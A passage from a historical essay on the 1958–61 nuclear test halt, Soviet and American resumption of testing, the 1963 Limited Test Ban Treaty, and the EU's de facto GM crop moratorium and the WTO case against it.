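The first Western draft, in December 1958, called for inspectors to visit every unexplained tremor equivalent to five kilotons or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones. With the new data, that could have meant well over a thousand visits a year worldwide. The Soviet delegation wanted a veto over each visit.

When Macmillan visited Moscow in early 1959, he suggested giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year, to use on whichever suspicious events it chose. A Soviet scientist had already suggested the idea privately to the British delegate. Khrushchev took it up in April and said that under such a quota there would be no need to vote on individual visits. That removed the quarrel over the veto, but the two sides now had to agree on a number.

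In February 1960 the Americans proposed a formula that would have given them about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government proposed three, but not until July. In May 1961 Kennedy's delegate offered a sliding scale from 12 to 20. Khrushchev told Kennedy in Vienna a few days later that anything above three would be espionage.

The difference mattered to the Americans because more inspections gave a much better chance of catching a secret test. Suppose the instruments record 100 suspicious events in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test site. Three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and 20 would have a 68 per cent chance. In practice the chances would have been lower, because inspectors would have had to search at least 200 square kilometres on each visit and could have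 missed the site. After hearings in April 1960, several members of Congress concluded that inspectors would almost never find anything. Good intelligence about where to look would have raised the chances.

However, the answer depends heavily on the number of suspicious events. If there were only 15 and five of them were tests, three inspections would have a 74 per cent chance of catching at least one test. The United States had proposed to count only tremors above magnitude 4.75, roughly the signal of a 20-kiloton explosion, and had assumed that 60 to 100 unexplained events of that size occurred in the Soviet Union each year. American research later put the figure at 10 to 15, which was about the number of inspections the Americans had been requesting.

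More control posts could also have replaced some inspections. Richard Latter, also of RAND, told Congress in 1960 that with 25 posts in the Soviet Union instead of 21, the number of inspections under one version of the American formula would fall from 16 to 6. But the Soviet government was offering only 15 posts.

Both sides saw inspection as more than a check on testing. Eisenhower valued it as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. In March 1960 the deputy defense secretary, James Douglas, argued that opening up the Soviet Union was worth more than anything the United States could gain from further tests. Khrushchev was right that the Americans hoped to learn about more than nuclear tests, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The Americans saw an offer of three visits as a request to trust the Soviets to be honest,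 and any treaty would need the votes of senators who would not do that.

### French bombs and an American spy plane

The talks came closest to success in the spring of 1960. On 11 February the Americans proposed banning all tests except those they thought nobody could check, mainly underground ones below magnitude 4.75. On 19 March the Soviet Union agreed, provided that all three powers also refrained from the smaller tests while scientists worked on better detection. McCone wanted to refuse. Eisenhower and Macmillan accepted most of the plan ten days later, but insisted that this extra moratorium be voluntary. The Soviet side wanted it to last four or five years and not lapse automatically. The Western governments wanted a shorter period, after which they would be free to test. They expected to settle this and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

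France exploded its first bomb on 13 February, two days after the American proposal. It tested again in April and December, and for a fourth time in April 1961. President Charles de Gaulle said he would give up his programme only if the other nuclear powers destroyed their weapons. The French tests had little effect in Geneva at first, and the Soviet delegation did not mention them until late September 1960.

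By March 1961 Tsarapkin was accusing the Western allies of a "division of labour" in which France tested on behalf of the others. Jacobson and Stein consider the accusation false, because the French devices were too simple to interest the Americans or the British. They accept that Moscow may have been genuinely worried about a growing French programme inside the Western alliance. But Tsarapkin made the accusation after three French tests, when the talks were already going badly, so the tests look more like a convenient grievance than the reason Soviet policy changed.

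The U-2 affair did more immediate damage. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory and captured the pilot. Khrushchev refused to go on with the Paris summit unless Eisenhower condemned the flights. Eisenhower would not, and the meeting collapsed. On 27 May Tsarapkin told the conference that the Soviet Union saw no need to do detection research on its own territory, although Soviet scientists had described their plans for it two weeks earlier. The delegates agreed on only one more piece of treaty text.

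Even so, nobody tested, and the delegates met 68 more times before the end of the year. On 28 May Khrushchev warned that he would resume testing if the United States did, which implied that he would not go first. Both governments had lost most of their hope of an agreement, but they still held back to avoid being blamed.

### Experiments of less than a pound

Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 also said that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Few readers probably knew what this covered. The previous June, designers at Los Alamos had warned that several American weapons might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive at a single point. Their doubts extended to four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military stopped producing some of them and tightened the rules for handling them.

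Normally the laboratory would have checked the weapon's safety with a nuclear test. Instead, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a Los Alamos report (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), its scientists fired weapon assemblies containing too little plutonium or enriched uranium for a chain reaction, then repeated the experiment with slightly more each time. They stopped while the nuclear energy released was still tiny, and judged the safety of the real weapon from the trend.

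Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that the president should understand exactly what the laboratory's staff were doing. Eisenhower secretly approved the plan, with energy release limited to the equivalent of one pound of high explosive, and Bradbury received word that this was "not a nuclear weapon test". The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, 50 to 100 feet underground in the first months, and the Livermore laboratory did fewer in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos, in June 1961, released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive, about 25 million times less than five kilotons.

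Whether these experiments broke the halt depends on what counts as a nuclear test, which the three governments had never defined. Thorn and Westervelt say the experiments were not nuclear explosions, since the conventional explosive released far more energy than the nuclear material, and that such experiments contribute almost nothing to designing new weapons. Both points are reasonable, although Thorn and Westervelt are not neutral, since they also argue that test bans are dangerous for a country that relies on nuclear weapons. But the experiments did give the United States useful information about its weapons, allow it to make one of them safer, and preserve some of the skills it would need to resume testing.

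Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow would have objected to the Los Alamos experiments. In 1960 the Americans openly planned some nuclear explosions for research into detecting underground tests. The Soviet delegation replied that it would consider the halt broken unless Soviet scientists could participate fully and examine the inside of the devices. The Americans offered to let all three powers inspect obsolete bombs from a common pool, but the Soviet Union would not contribute any, and Washington postponed the explosions. It did not offer the Soviet Union an inspection of the Los Alamos experiments. Those experiments complied with the literal terms of Eisenhower's public promise, but he could rely on that reading only because the Soviet government did not know about them.

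### Public opinion after the tests stopped

Public debate in the United States about the halt was "almost nil" for its first year, according to TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. Jacobson and Stein also found that the negotiations aroused little public interest except at a few dramatic moments. One likely reason is that the three powers were no longer adding fallout to the air, which had been the most alarming part of the problem. A dispute about seismometers was much harder to campaign on than contaminated milk.

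Campaigners kept up some pressure. In early 1959, 22 prominent Americans, including Eleanor Roosevelt, urged the three leaders to sign a treaty even at some risk of cheating. That November the Federation of American Scientists criticised former president Harry Truman's views on testing, arguing in *FAS Scores Truman on Testing* (1959) that only a worldwide ban would keep more countries from developing the bomb. About 15,000 people rallied in London in March 1959 for British nuclear disarmament. Macmillan faced an election that year and almost no domestic pressure in the other direction, which may help explain why he worked so hard to keep the talks going.

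In 1958 campaigners had needed to persuade governments to stop testing. Once the halt began, it continued if governments did nothing, so much weaker public feeling against testing could help preserve it. When Eisenhower's advisers argued in December 1959 about resuming tests, even those in favour proposed testing only underground or possibly in space, not in the atmosphere.

By the summer of 1961 American opinion had turned against the halt. In a July Gallup poll, respondents favoured resuming tests unilaterally by more than two to one. The Joint Chiefs had been pressing Kennedy since February to resume if the talks failed. A panel of scientists told him that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, that there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume. Kennedy said in early August that the country should clearly test again "fairly soon",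 but that the United Nations was a serious problem. The previous autumn the United States had abstained on two General Assembly resolutions calling for the halt to continue, while Britain and the Soviet Union voted for both. Foreign opinion, which had worried Dulles in 1958, was now restraining Kennedy despite the support for testing at home.

Many signs that the halt was weakening appeared early. By the end of 1959, officials had wanted shorter renewals, claimed the right to resume testing and suspected cheating that they could not prove. The halt lasted another 20 months, so these signs were poor predictors. A more serious sign came in 1961, when the Soviet delegation demanded that three administrators, one from its own bloc, jointly run the control system, and then tied a test ban to general disarmament. Kennedy's negotiator, Arthur Dean, came to believe that the talks were pointless and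 that the Soviet Union was preparing to test. Once neither side expected a treaty, a government had much less to lose if resuming tests ended the talks.

Test preparations would have been the best warning that the Soviet Union was about to resume testing, but it could easily hide them. In late July 1961 Kennedy decided that the United States should prepare to test, but should not test before 1962. The Soviet Union tested first, although most of the public debate about ending the halt had taken place in Washington.

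## From the return to testing in 1961 to the treaty of 1963

On 21 June 1961 Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests as soon as the United States did. On 10 July, although the Americans had still not tested, he called his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them he planned to start again that autumn.

Only Andrei Sakharov objected openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would teach the designers little and damage international security. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Sakharov then went back to his laboratory and took charge of the largest bomb in the series.

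Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume testing. Wellerstein gives more weight to the crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western occupation rights in West Berlin. He thought Kennedy weak, and he had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States. Igor Usatchev, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, told an American colleague in September that his government was also reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. Eisenhower's scientists had expected a halt to preserve the American lead, but that lead gave the Soviet Union a reason to end the halt.

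The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. It accused the Americans of preparing to test underground, and mentioned designs for bombs of up to 100 megatons. The first explosion followed on 1 September.

### The 50-megaton bomb

On 17 October Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that the series would probably end with a 50-megaton explosion. Ten days later the UN General Assembly "solemnly appealed" to him not to go ahead. On 30 October a bomber dropped the device over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. It was more than three times as powerful as Bravo, and nobody has exploded a larger one since.

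The design could have produced 100 megatons. Uranium around the fusion fuel would have supplied half of that yield and most of the fallout, and Sakharov had it replaced with lead. He had calculated in 1958 that even a "clean" bomb would cause 6,600 deaths per megaton over 8,000 years, mainly through carbon-14. By that figure, the reduced bomb would still kill about 330,000 people. Sakharov hoped that after such an extreme test his government would not want to hold any more in the atmosphere, but it held many more in 1962.

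Two of the designers, Viktor Adamskii and Yuri Smirnov, wrote in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994) that the bomb never had any military significance and was "a one-time demonstration of force". That is a fair description of the 50-megaton device, which barely fitted under its aircraft, but the Soviet Union also tested warheads that it meant to use in the same series.

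### What secret preparation was worth

Khrushchev gave his scientists 53 days' notice of the first test and the Americans two. The scientists had kept working on new designs during the halt, as The National Interest's *Russia's 57-Megaton Tsar Bomb* notes, so they had many to test.

| | Soviet series, autumn 1961 | American underground series | American Pacific series |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 | 25 April 1962 |
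| Time after the first Soviet test | – | 14 days | 236 days |
| Where | Almost all in the atmosphere | Nevada, underground | Mostly in the atmosphere |
| Size | Nearly 60 tests in about nine weeks, the largest 50 megatons | First test 2.6 kilotons | More than 30 tests, about 40 megatons in total |

Kennedy wanted his first test to be larger than the first Soviet one, which American analysts estimated at 100 to 150 kilotons. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, told him that nothing large would be ready by 15 September. With the Pacific test site closed, the United States did not test in the atmosphere until long after the Soviet Union had finished its autumn series. That series included a bomb more powerful than all the American Pacific tests of 1962 combined.

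When one side breaks a halt, its head start is roughly the time its rival needs to get ready, minus the warning the rival receives. If the Americans had learned of Khrushchev's order on 10 July and begun work at once, they would have gained 51 days but still started atmospheric tests about six months late. Keeping a test site in working order would have helped them much more than better intelligence.

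This calculation exaggerates the technical delay, because Kennedy was also hesitating. He allowed preparations in the autumn. In March he announced that he would cancel the Pacific tests if Khrushchev signed a treaty with inspections, according to NZPA-Reuter's *"Test Or Treaty" Offer*. He did not authorise the tests until 18 April.

The Soviet head start did not overturn the military balance. When Kennedy met Macmillan in Bermuda in December 1961, American and British experts agreed that the United States was still ahead overall. They thought the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years, especially in missile defence, if the Americans did not resume atmospheric testing. The Soviet Union had gained some months of testing without competition, but would have needed several more rounds like that to take the lead.

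### Why world opinion did not stop the tests

On 6 September 1961 Nehru visited the Kremlin with a letter from 25 leaders of non-aligned countries, who had just met in Belgrade. He told Khrushchev that the new tests were "a blow to the world public", which had believed testing was over, partly because Khrushchev had encouraged that belief. According to the Soviet minutes, published as the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev replied that the West had met his proposals on Germany with threats of war, that it understood military strength better than concessions, and that his country had carried out less than a third as many tests as its opponents.

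Khrushchev saw some value in world opinion. Earlier in the same conversation he had asked the neutral countries to use it on Kennedy, who he thought wanted peace but needed support against militarists at home. He expected it to influence an elected president with nervous allies, but no voter could remove Khrushchev himself, and his allies in Eastern Europe could not leave. Dulles had feared losing allies in 1958, whereas Khrushchev risked some goodwill in neutral countries, and in the summer of 1961 he cared more about frightening the West. The Geneva talks no longer restrained him either, because neither side expected them to succeed.

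Time described anger across Western Europe and noted that even groups which usually criticised American weapons had turned on Moscow. A Tokyo institute cabled Khrushchev, and Bertrand Russell's Committee of 100 organised a sit-down protest in London. Khrushchev replied to Russell that the tests would help ensure that mankind never experienced nuclear war, according to the summary of his letter in the BRACERS catalogue of Russell's correspondence. He had prepared the tests in secret, so campaigners had two days to object before the first explosion. By December he was telling trade unionists that his government would have been "slobbering idiots" not to test, Time reported.

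Kennedy paid more attention to public opinion. On 3 September he and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests without inspection. Two days later, after the third Soviet explosion, he ordered American tests to resume. He explained to his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, "They had spit in our eye three times." But he kept the first tests underground, and according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, his announcement stressed that the opening one had "produced no fallout". Before the Pacific series, he worried that a test planned for Nevada would make a mushroom cloud that people could photograph.

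Kennedy's officials also tried to direct public anger at Soviet tests without turning it against American ones. In October the State Department told its diplomats to attack the 50-megaton test for its size, and to avoid arguments that would make American atmospheric tests politically impossible. Seaborg advised Kennedy to approve such tests while the Soviet series was still running, because the reaction would be worse later. Public opinion had delayed the American return to atmospheric testing and affected its form, but the United States had not been planning to resume testing first.

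### New fallout and new protest

The tests of 1961 and 1962 increased fallout again. By 1963 the air of the northern hemisphere contained nearly twice as much carbon-14 as it had before testing began. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers who had been collecting children's milk teeth found that strontium-90 was building up in the teeth. In the summer of 1962 health officials in Utah had milk diverted from fresh sale because it contained radioactive iodine from tests in Nevada.

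Women Strike for Peace grew out of this alarm. Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator in Washington, and a few friends called on women to leave their homes and jobs for a day. On 1 November 1961, two days after the giant Soviet test, women demonstrated in about 60 American cities. The organisers put the total at 50,000, which may be too high. The women appealed to both governments and presented themselves as mothers worried about milk, which made it harder to dismiss them as Communists. A congressional committee still tried to do so in December 1962. The women brought babies and flowers to the hearings, and much of the press made fun of the committee.

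In January 1962 Kennedy saw the women picketing the White House in the rain and told reporters that he had received their message. Three months later he resumed atmospheric tests. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, nevertheless gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling more credit for the 1963 treaty than he gave arms-control officials inside the government. Wiesner saw Kennedy often and had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters at his own colleagues' expense. Still, this was his impression of what had moved Kennedy, and it doesn't explain why Khrushchev agreed to the treaty.

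### Three inspections or eight

In August 1962 the Americans and British offered the Soviet Union two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests and required some inspections, with the number left open. The other would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and required no inspections. The Soviet government rejected both. It objected to foreign inspectors and said it would not accept a treaty that left underground tests legal.

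Two months later the Soviet Union and the United States came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Burr and Montford think the crisis made both governments keener on a test ban. At the end of the year Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections annually, which he had refused to do since late 1961. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him.

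The Americans had by then reduced their demand from as many as 20 inspections to between eight and ten. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviets would not accept more than three, and the talks failed in January 1963. Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor and a founder of SANE, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections and that the American answer had made him look foolish.

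Besides being two inspections apart, the two sides had not agreed how inspections under a comprehensive ban would work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that a full ban would invite cheating, and Kennedy's advisers doubted that the Senate would approve one over their objections. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he would not add a single inspection and that Western scientists wanted to bring in spies. Research had considerably reduced the scientific uncertainty about earthquakes by this time, but the two governments still did not trust each other.

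### Kennedy's speech and the Moscow talks

Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev that spring, and Kennedy used some of Cousins's wording in his speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. Kennedy called for less hostility towards the Soviet Union, announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests.

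Averell Harriman of the United States and Lord Hailsham of Britain met Khrushchev on 15 July and first raised a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of inspections, and when they proposed safeguards against espionage, he compared them to a cat promising not to eat mice. The negotiators then turned to the limited ban and finished the text in less than two weeks.

The treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. It set no time limit and required no inspections. A country could leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject endangered its supreme interests. The Americans wanted this clause chiefly because of China, which had not yet tested a bomb. The three governments signed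 on 5 August.

### Why leaving out underground tests made agreement possible

Limiting the ban to tests that could be detected from abroad removed the verification problem. American listening stations had picked up the first Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost at once, without a visit to the site. Khrushchev would not have to accept inspectors, and senators had less reason to worry about cheating.

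The limited ban also let the weapons laboratories continue their work, so their allies in Washington could accept it. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: an energetic programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, readiness to return to atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. The third condition came directly from the experience of 1961. The United States kept ships, aircraft and staff available for atmospheric tests until 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total.

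Kennedy still had to work for public support. In August he reportedly told Cousins that letters to Congress were running about 15 to one against a ban. Campaigners and the White House worked together to build support for the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

These advantages do not explain why agreement came in 1963, since Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy had done so in 1961 and 1962. By 1963 the Soviet Union had completed two very large series of tests and had less to lose by stopping. It had also quarrelled openly with China. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as opponents of a popular cause, and the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador much the same at a reception.

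Soviet scientists may have helped too. Adamskii has described how he and his colleagues, worried about fallout, urged their government to accept a ban that exempted underground tests. Sakharov did the same after failing to prevent a test in September 1962 that he considered technically pointless. The American Institute of Physics credits him with convincing the leadership. The Soviet government already knew of the idea from repeated American offers, so the scientists probably only made it more acceptable at home.

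### Fallout, tests and weapons after 1963

The treaty did most to reduce fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again, though some underground tests leaked radioactive material. The amount of carbon-14 in the air began to fall almost immediately as the oceans and plants absorbed it. France and China refused to sign. France carried out about 50 atmospheric tests in the Pacific, the last in 1974, and China carried out 23 between 1964 and 1980, but together they added much less fallout than the superpowers had.

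Sakharov believed that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives and possibly millions. By his estimate of 6,600 deaths per megaton, preventing about 150 megatons of tests would save about a million lives. The superpowers had exploded more than that in 1961 and 1962, so his claim is plausible if his estimate is right. That estimate, like others of deaths from fallout, assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses.

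The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. The three powers had carried out fewer than 600 before they signed it, and they carried out about 1,200 afterwards, nearly all underground.

The treaty also did little to slow the arms race. The American stockpile grew to about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. The treaty did block the development of bombs too large to test underground. In early 1963 the Pentagon had formally asked for a bomb of roughly 50 megatons, which would produce a fireball with a radius of about three miles. But such weapons were heavy and clumsy, and designers could use underground tests to perfect the smaller warheads that both sides wanted, including those that let one missile strike several targets.

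Kennedy had hoped to keep more countries from getting the bomb. His arms-control agency doubted that a test ban alone would do much to prevent this, but thought it would make later agreements easier. China exploded its first bomb 14 months after the signing.

### A public health success that weakened the campaign

Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success but also a sign of failure, because it made underground testing routine. The treaty removed the fear of fallout, which had brought many people into the campaign, but the laboratories kept working. SANE and CND both lost much of their support after 1963. The Vietnam War and the civil rights movement also drew activists away, so the treaty was probably not the only cause.

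Whether campaigners should have held out for a comprehensive ban depends on whether they could have got one. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections, the Joint Chiefs were opposed, and the Senate would probably have followed them. Refusing the limited treaty in 1963 would most likely have led to more atmospheric tests. These would have kept the public angry and might eventually have forced a wider agreement, but they would also have caused deaths that the campaign existed to prevent.

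The critics are right, however, about what followed the 1963 treaty. Governments had promised in its preamble to keep negotiating an end to all tests, but with little public pressure they took 33 years to agree on the text of a comprehensive ban. The United States signed the ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

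## Keeping the GM halt in place and ending it, 1999–2004 and after

The nuclear halt lasted only while no government wanted to be the first to resume testing. The European halt was easier to keep, because it continued as long as enough ministers withheld their votes and the Commission let them. But in June 1999 five governments had said they would refuse approvals until the EU passed certain laws. Once it began to pass them, those governments had to start approving products or find another reason not to.

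### New laws and new conditions

In March 2001 the EU adopted Directive 2001/18, the stricter approval law that ministers had agreed on in outline in Luxembourg. Companies now had to assess delayed and indirect as well as immediate environmental effects. Authorities had to consult the public and phase out certain antibiotic resistance genes, which developers used to identify altered cells. The directive replaced the 1990 law on 17 October 2002. In 1999, officials had expected approvals to resume once it did.

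Environment ministers met in Luxembourg that same day and refused to reopen approvals. A Friends of the Earth press release, reproduced in GMWatch's *EU member states refuse to reconsider the moratorium* (2002), reported that the Commission would leave the approval process to companies and member states. That returned the decision to the governments blocking it. Companies also had to bring their pending applications up to the new standard by January 2003, so the new law at first caused more delay.

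The refusal was consistent with the five governments' declaration of 1999, because the labelling and traceability rules they had asked for were still before Parliament and the Council. But several governments added new demands, first for rules on who would pay for environmental damage and later for rules on "coexistence", which means keeping GM crops from mixing with a neighbour's ordinary or organic ones.

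| What ministers asked for | What the EU did | What happened to approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter approval procedure | Directive 2001/18, in effect from 17 October 2002 | Ministers refused the same day to reopen them |
| Labelling and traceability | Two regulations of September 2003, in effect from April 2004 | Ministers deadlocked on the first product that month |
| Liability for environmental damage | A directive of April 2004, which states had until 2007 to carry out | The Commission resumed approvals in May 2004 |
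| Coexistence of GM and other crops | Commission guidelines of July 2003, with the rules left to each state | Disputes over growing GM crops continued |

The 2003 regulations ended the labelling exemption for refined oils and similar ingredients. A product made from a GM crop now needed a label even if a laboratory could detect no GM material in it, and every company in the supply chain had to keep records for five years. Food with up to 0.9 per cent of approved GM material needed no label if the mixing was accidental. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed also needed no label, although most GM crops entering Europe went into feed.

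The regulations also gave the scientific assessment to a new body, the European Food Safety Authority, and let companies file one application for both food and feed. They did not change the weakest part of the procedure, the vote by national governments.

Coexistence was a real problem that became urgent only when large-scale growing seemed likely, so the extra conditions were not merely a pretext for never approving anything, as critics believed. But a vote in December 2003 supports the critics. By then labelling and traceability rules were law and due to apply within months, yet a committee of national officials split six to six, with three abstentions, on Syngenta's Bt11 sweetcorn. Scott's *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet* lists the six in favour as Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Britain. None of the five governments that had asked for the rules in 1999 voted in favour.

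### The complaint to the World Trade Organization

The United States, Canada and Argentina opened their case in May 2003, four months before the EU adopted the labelling laws. They had waited more than four years, and the refusal of October 2002 suggested that new legislation might not be enough. American officials also worried that the halt would spread. According to *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a 2007 study by Oliva and Zarrilli for the UN's trade and development body, the United States said in its first submission that the European moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and hold back research.

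The commissioners disagreed on how to reply. On 12 May the health commissioner, David Byrne, predicted that "the moratorium will be history" by the time a panel heard the case. The next day the trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, spoke of a "so-called 'moratorium'" and said that the EU was processing applications. *The EU Moratorium on Agricultural Biotech Products* (2003), a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative, printed the two remarks together.

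Byrne was wrong about the date. WTO members set up the panel at the end of August, and the first approval came almost nine months later.

### The approval of Bt11 sweetcorn, May 2004

The six governments that supported Bt11 in December 2003 had only 33 of the 62 votes needed. In January 2004 the Commission sent the product to ministers anyway. On the same day it took the first step towards approving NK603, a Monsanto maize. Its announcement, published by Times Higher Education as *Commission Pushes for GMO Green Light* (2004), described this as a signal to member states and trading partners, and mentioned the EU's international obligations.

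Agriculture ministers considered Bt11 on 26 April, eight days after the new labelling rules took effect, but could not reach a qualified majority for or against it. The decision therefore returned to the Commission, which approved the sweetcorn for ten years on 19 May. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) reported that the commissioners agreed by consensus and that the news came "as no surprise".

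The Commission chose a product that was easy to approve. European farmers would not grow the sweetcorn, and Syngenta expected to sell very little of it, according to RFE/RL (2004). Europeans were already eating the same maize line, because the EU had allowed imports of Bt11 grain since 1998 and food companies used it in oil, flour, syrup and snacks, according to the Commission's press release *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (Times Higher Education, 2004). The new decision covered sweetcorn that people would eat whole, canned or fresh, and required it to be labelled as genetically modified.

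The Commission had the power to approve products alone throughout the halt, and the new laws are one reason it waited until 2004 to use it. In 1999 it needed the votes of reluctant governments to pass those laws, and by April 2004 they had passed. The Commission could also tell the public that shoppers now had a choice.

The WTO case was another. On 17 May, two days before the approval, the EU filed its main defence, European Communities (2004). Its lawyers were denying that any moratorium existed, and an approval made that easier to argue. The case probably affected the date more than the outcome, because the Commission had proposed the labelling laws in 2001, well before the complaint, and had wanted to restart approvals in 2002. Without the case, the Commission might have allowed ministers another year of argument about coexistence.

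### How the panel dealt with an undeclared halt

The panel published its report in September 2006, more than two years after the halt ended. It first had to decide whether anyone could bring a case against a measure that no government admitted to.

The EU asked for an early ruling that the complaints were too vague, and contrasted the alleged halt with a moratorium that New Zealand had passed into law. Canada answered that the EU should not be able to use its own lack of openness as a defence. The panel found the complaints clear enough. It reasoned in its report, published by the WTO, that a government's informal measures often have no name, date of adoption or legal status that a complainant could cite. The EU had also produced no evidence that the complainants could have described the halt more precisely.

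This settled only that the case could go ahead. To decide whether the halt had existed, the panel examined officials' public statements and the handling of individual applications. The United States had devoted a whole section of its first submission to statements by Commission and national officials, and the intentions that ministers had openly declared in Luxembourg served as evidence against the EU. The panel then checked whether the treatment of each application fitted a general intention to prevent approvals, and concluded that it did from June 1999 to 29 August 2003.

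### Why the panel found undue delay

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel took this to mean without unjustifiable loss of time, and gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. One GM potato had been awaiting approval for more than seven years, yet the panel was not convinced that the delay was undue.

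The panel considered two possible excuses for the general halt. The first, which the five governments had given in 1999, was that the existing law was inadequate. The panel replied that a government may take the time it needs to check whether a product meets its requirements, but that rules it has not yet passed do not count as requirements. To secure labelling and tracing, the EU could have approved products on condition that companies provided both.

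That answer is hard to fault legally, but it slightly misses the political problem. A special condition on one product would not have given shoppers information about the GM soya already on sale, and governments wanted to show voters that they had changed the whole system.

The second excuse was that the science was still developing and called for caution. The panel accepted that governments could be cautious, within limits. If caution could justify any delay, it would "swallow the discipline", meaning the duty to decide would no longer bind anyone. A government could still decide on incomplete evidence, by refusing a product or restricting it. The panel declined to rule on the EU's further argument that the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before they have proof, had become a general rule of international law.

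It also said that it "did not examine whether biotech products in general are safe or not", according to GMWatch's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues*. Both sides had hoped for more. The complainants did not get a ruling that GM food was safe, and the EU's approval law stayed in force because nobody had challenged it.

The EU lost more clearly on the national bans. EU scientists had already assessed the banned crops, so the panel held that governments could not claim there was too little evidence for an assessment. Because the governments had not based the bans on a proper assessment of their own, the bans broke the agreement.

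*Prior Approval Systems and the Substance – Procedure Dichotomy*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, criticises the WTO panel for treating the halt as a procedural delay when it amounted to a ban on selling new GM products. A ban needs a scientific basis, and the national bans had failed that test. European governments never declared a moratorium, which made the halt look like a delay, and the WTO judged it by the easier standard for delays.

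The ruling had little direct effect. The panel asked the EU to correct the general moratorium only if it had not already ended, and the EU said that it had. According to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, the Commission had taken decisions on ten GM products since the complaint and was reviewing more than 30 others. An EU official called the outcome "a mixed bag", according to a news report carried by Our World Is Not for Sale, while the Americans complained that approvals were still too slow. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in early 2008 but suspended the request. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks.

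### Deadlock without a moratorium

Since 2004 the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import as food and feed, nearly always in the way it approved Bt11. Governments vote, neither side gets a qualified majority, and the Commission decides. Elisabeth Waigmann of the European Food Safety Authority told the British Parliament's Science and Technology Committee that "typically in the GMO area no qualified majority is reached".

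EU countries were still deadlocked over GM approvals in the summer of 2026. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported the latest votes to the WTO. On 2 June an appeal committee of national representatives reached "no opinion" on a GM maize and on renewals for a soybean and another maize, and the Commission adopted the decisions on 29 June. On 15 July the committee reached no opinion on three more. This was the EU's 210th update in the series, filed 20 years after the ruling.

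The arrangement suits many governments. Ministers can vote against a GM product or abstain, knowing that the Commission will approve it and take the blame. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of it GM, so ministers would face angry farmers if approvals stopped.

### National bans and the 2015 opt-out

Governments were much more wary of GM crops that farmers might plant near their voters. In June 2005 the Commission asked environment ministers to end eight national bans on approved crops, and 22 of the 25 governments voted to keep them. Ministers had failed to reach a qualified majority for or against tinned GM sweetcorn, but they easily reached one to defend each other's bans. Even some governments that accepted GM imports did not want Brussels to force a crop on an unwilling country.

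The WTO ruling did not change this. In December 2006, a month after it became binding, ministers again refused to make Austria lift its bans on two kinds of maize. In 2008 Austria allowed imports of both but kept its ban on growing them, and its fields stayed free of GM crops.

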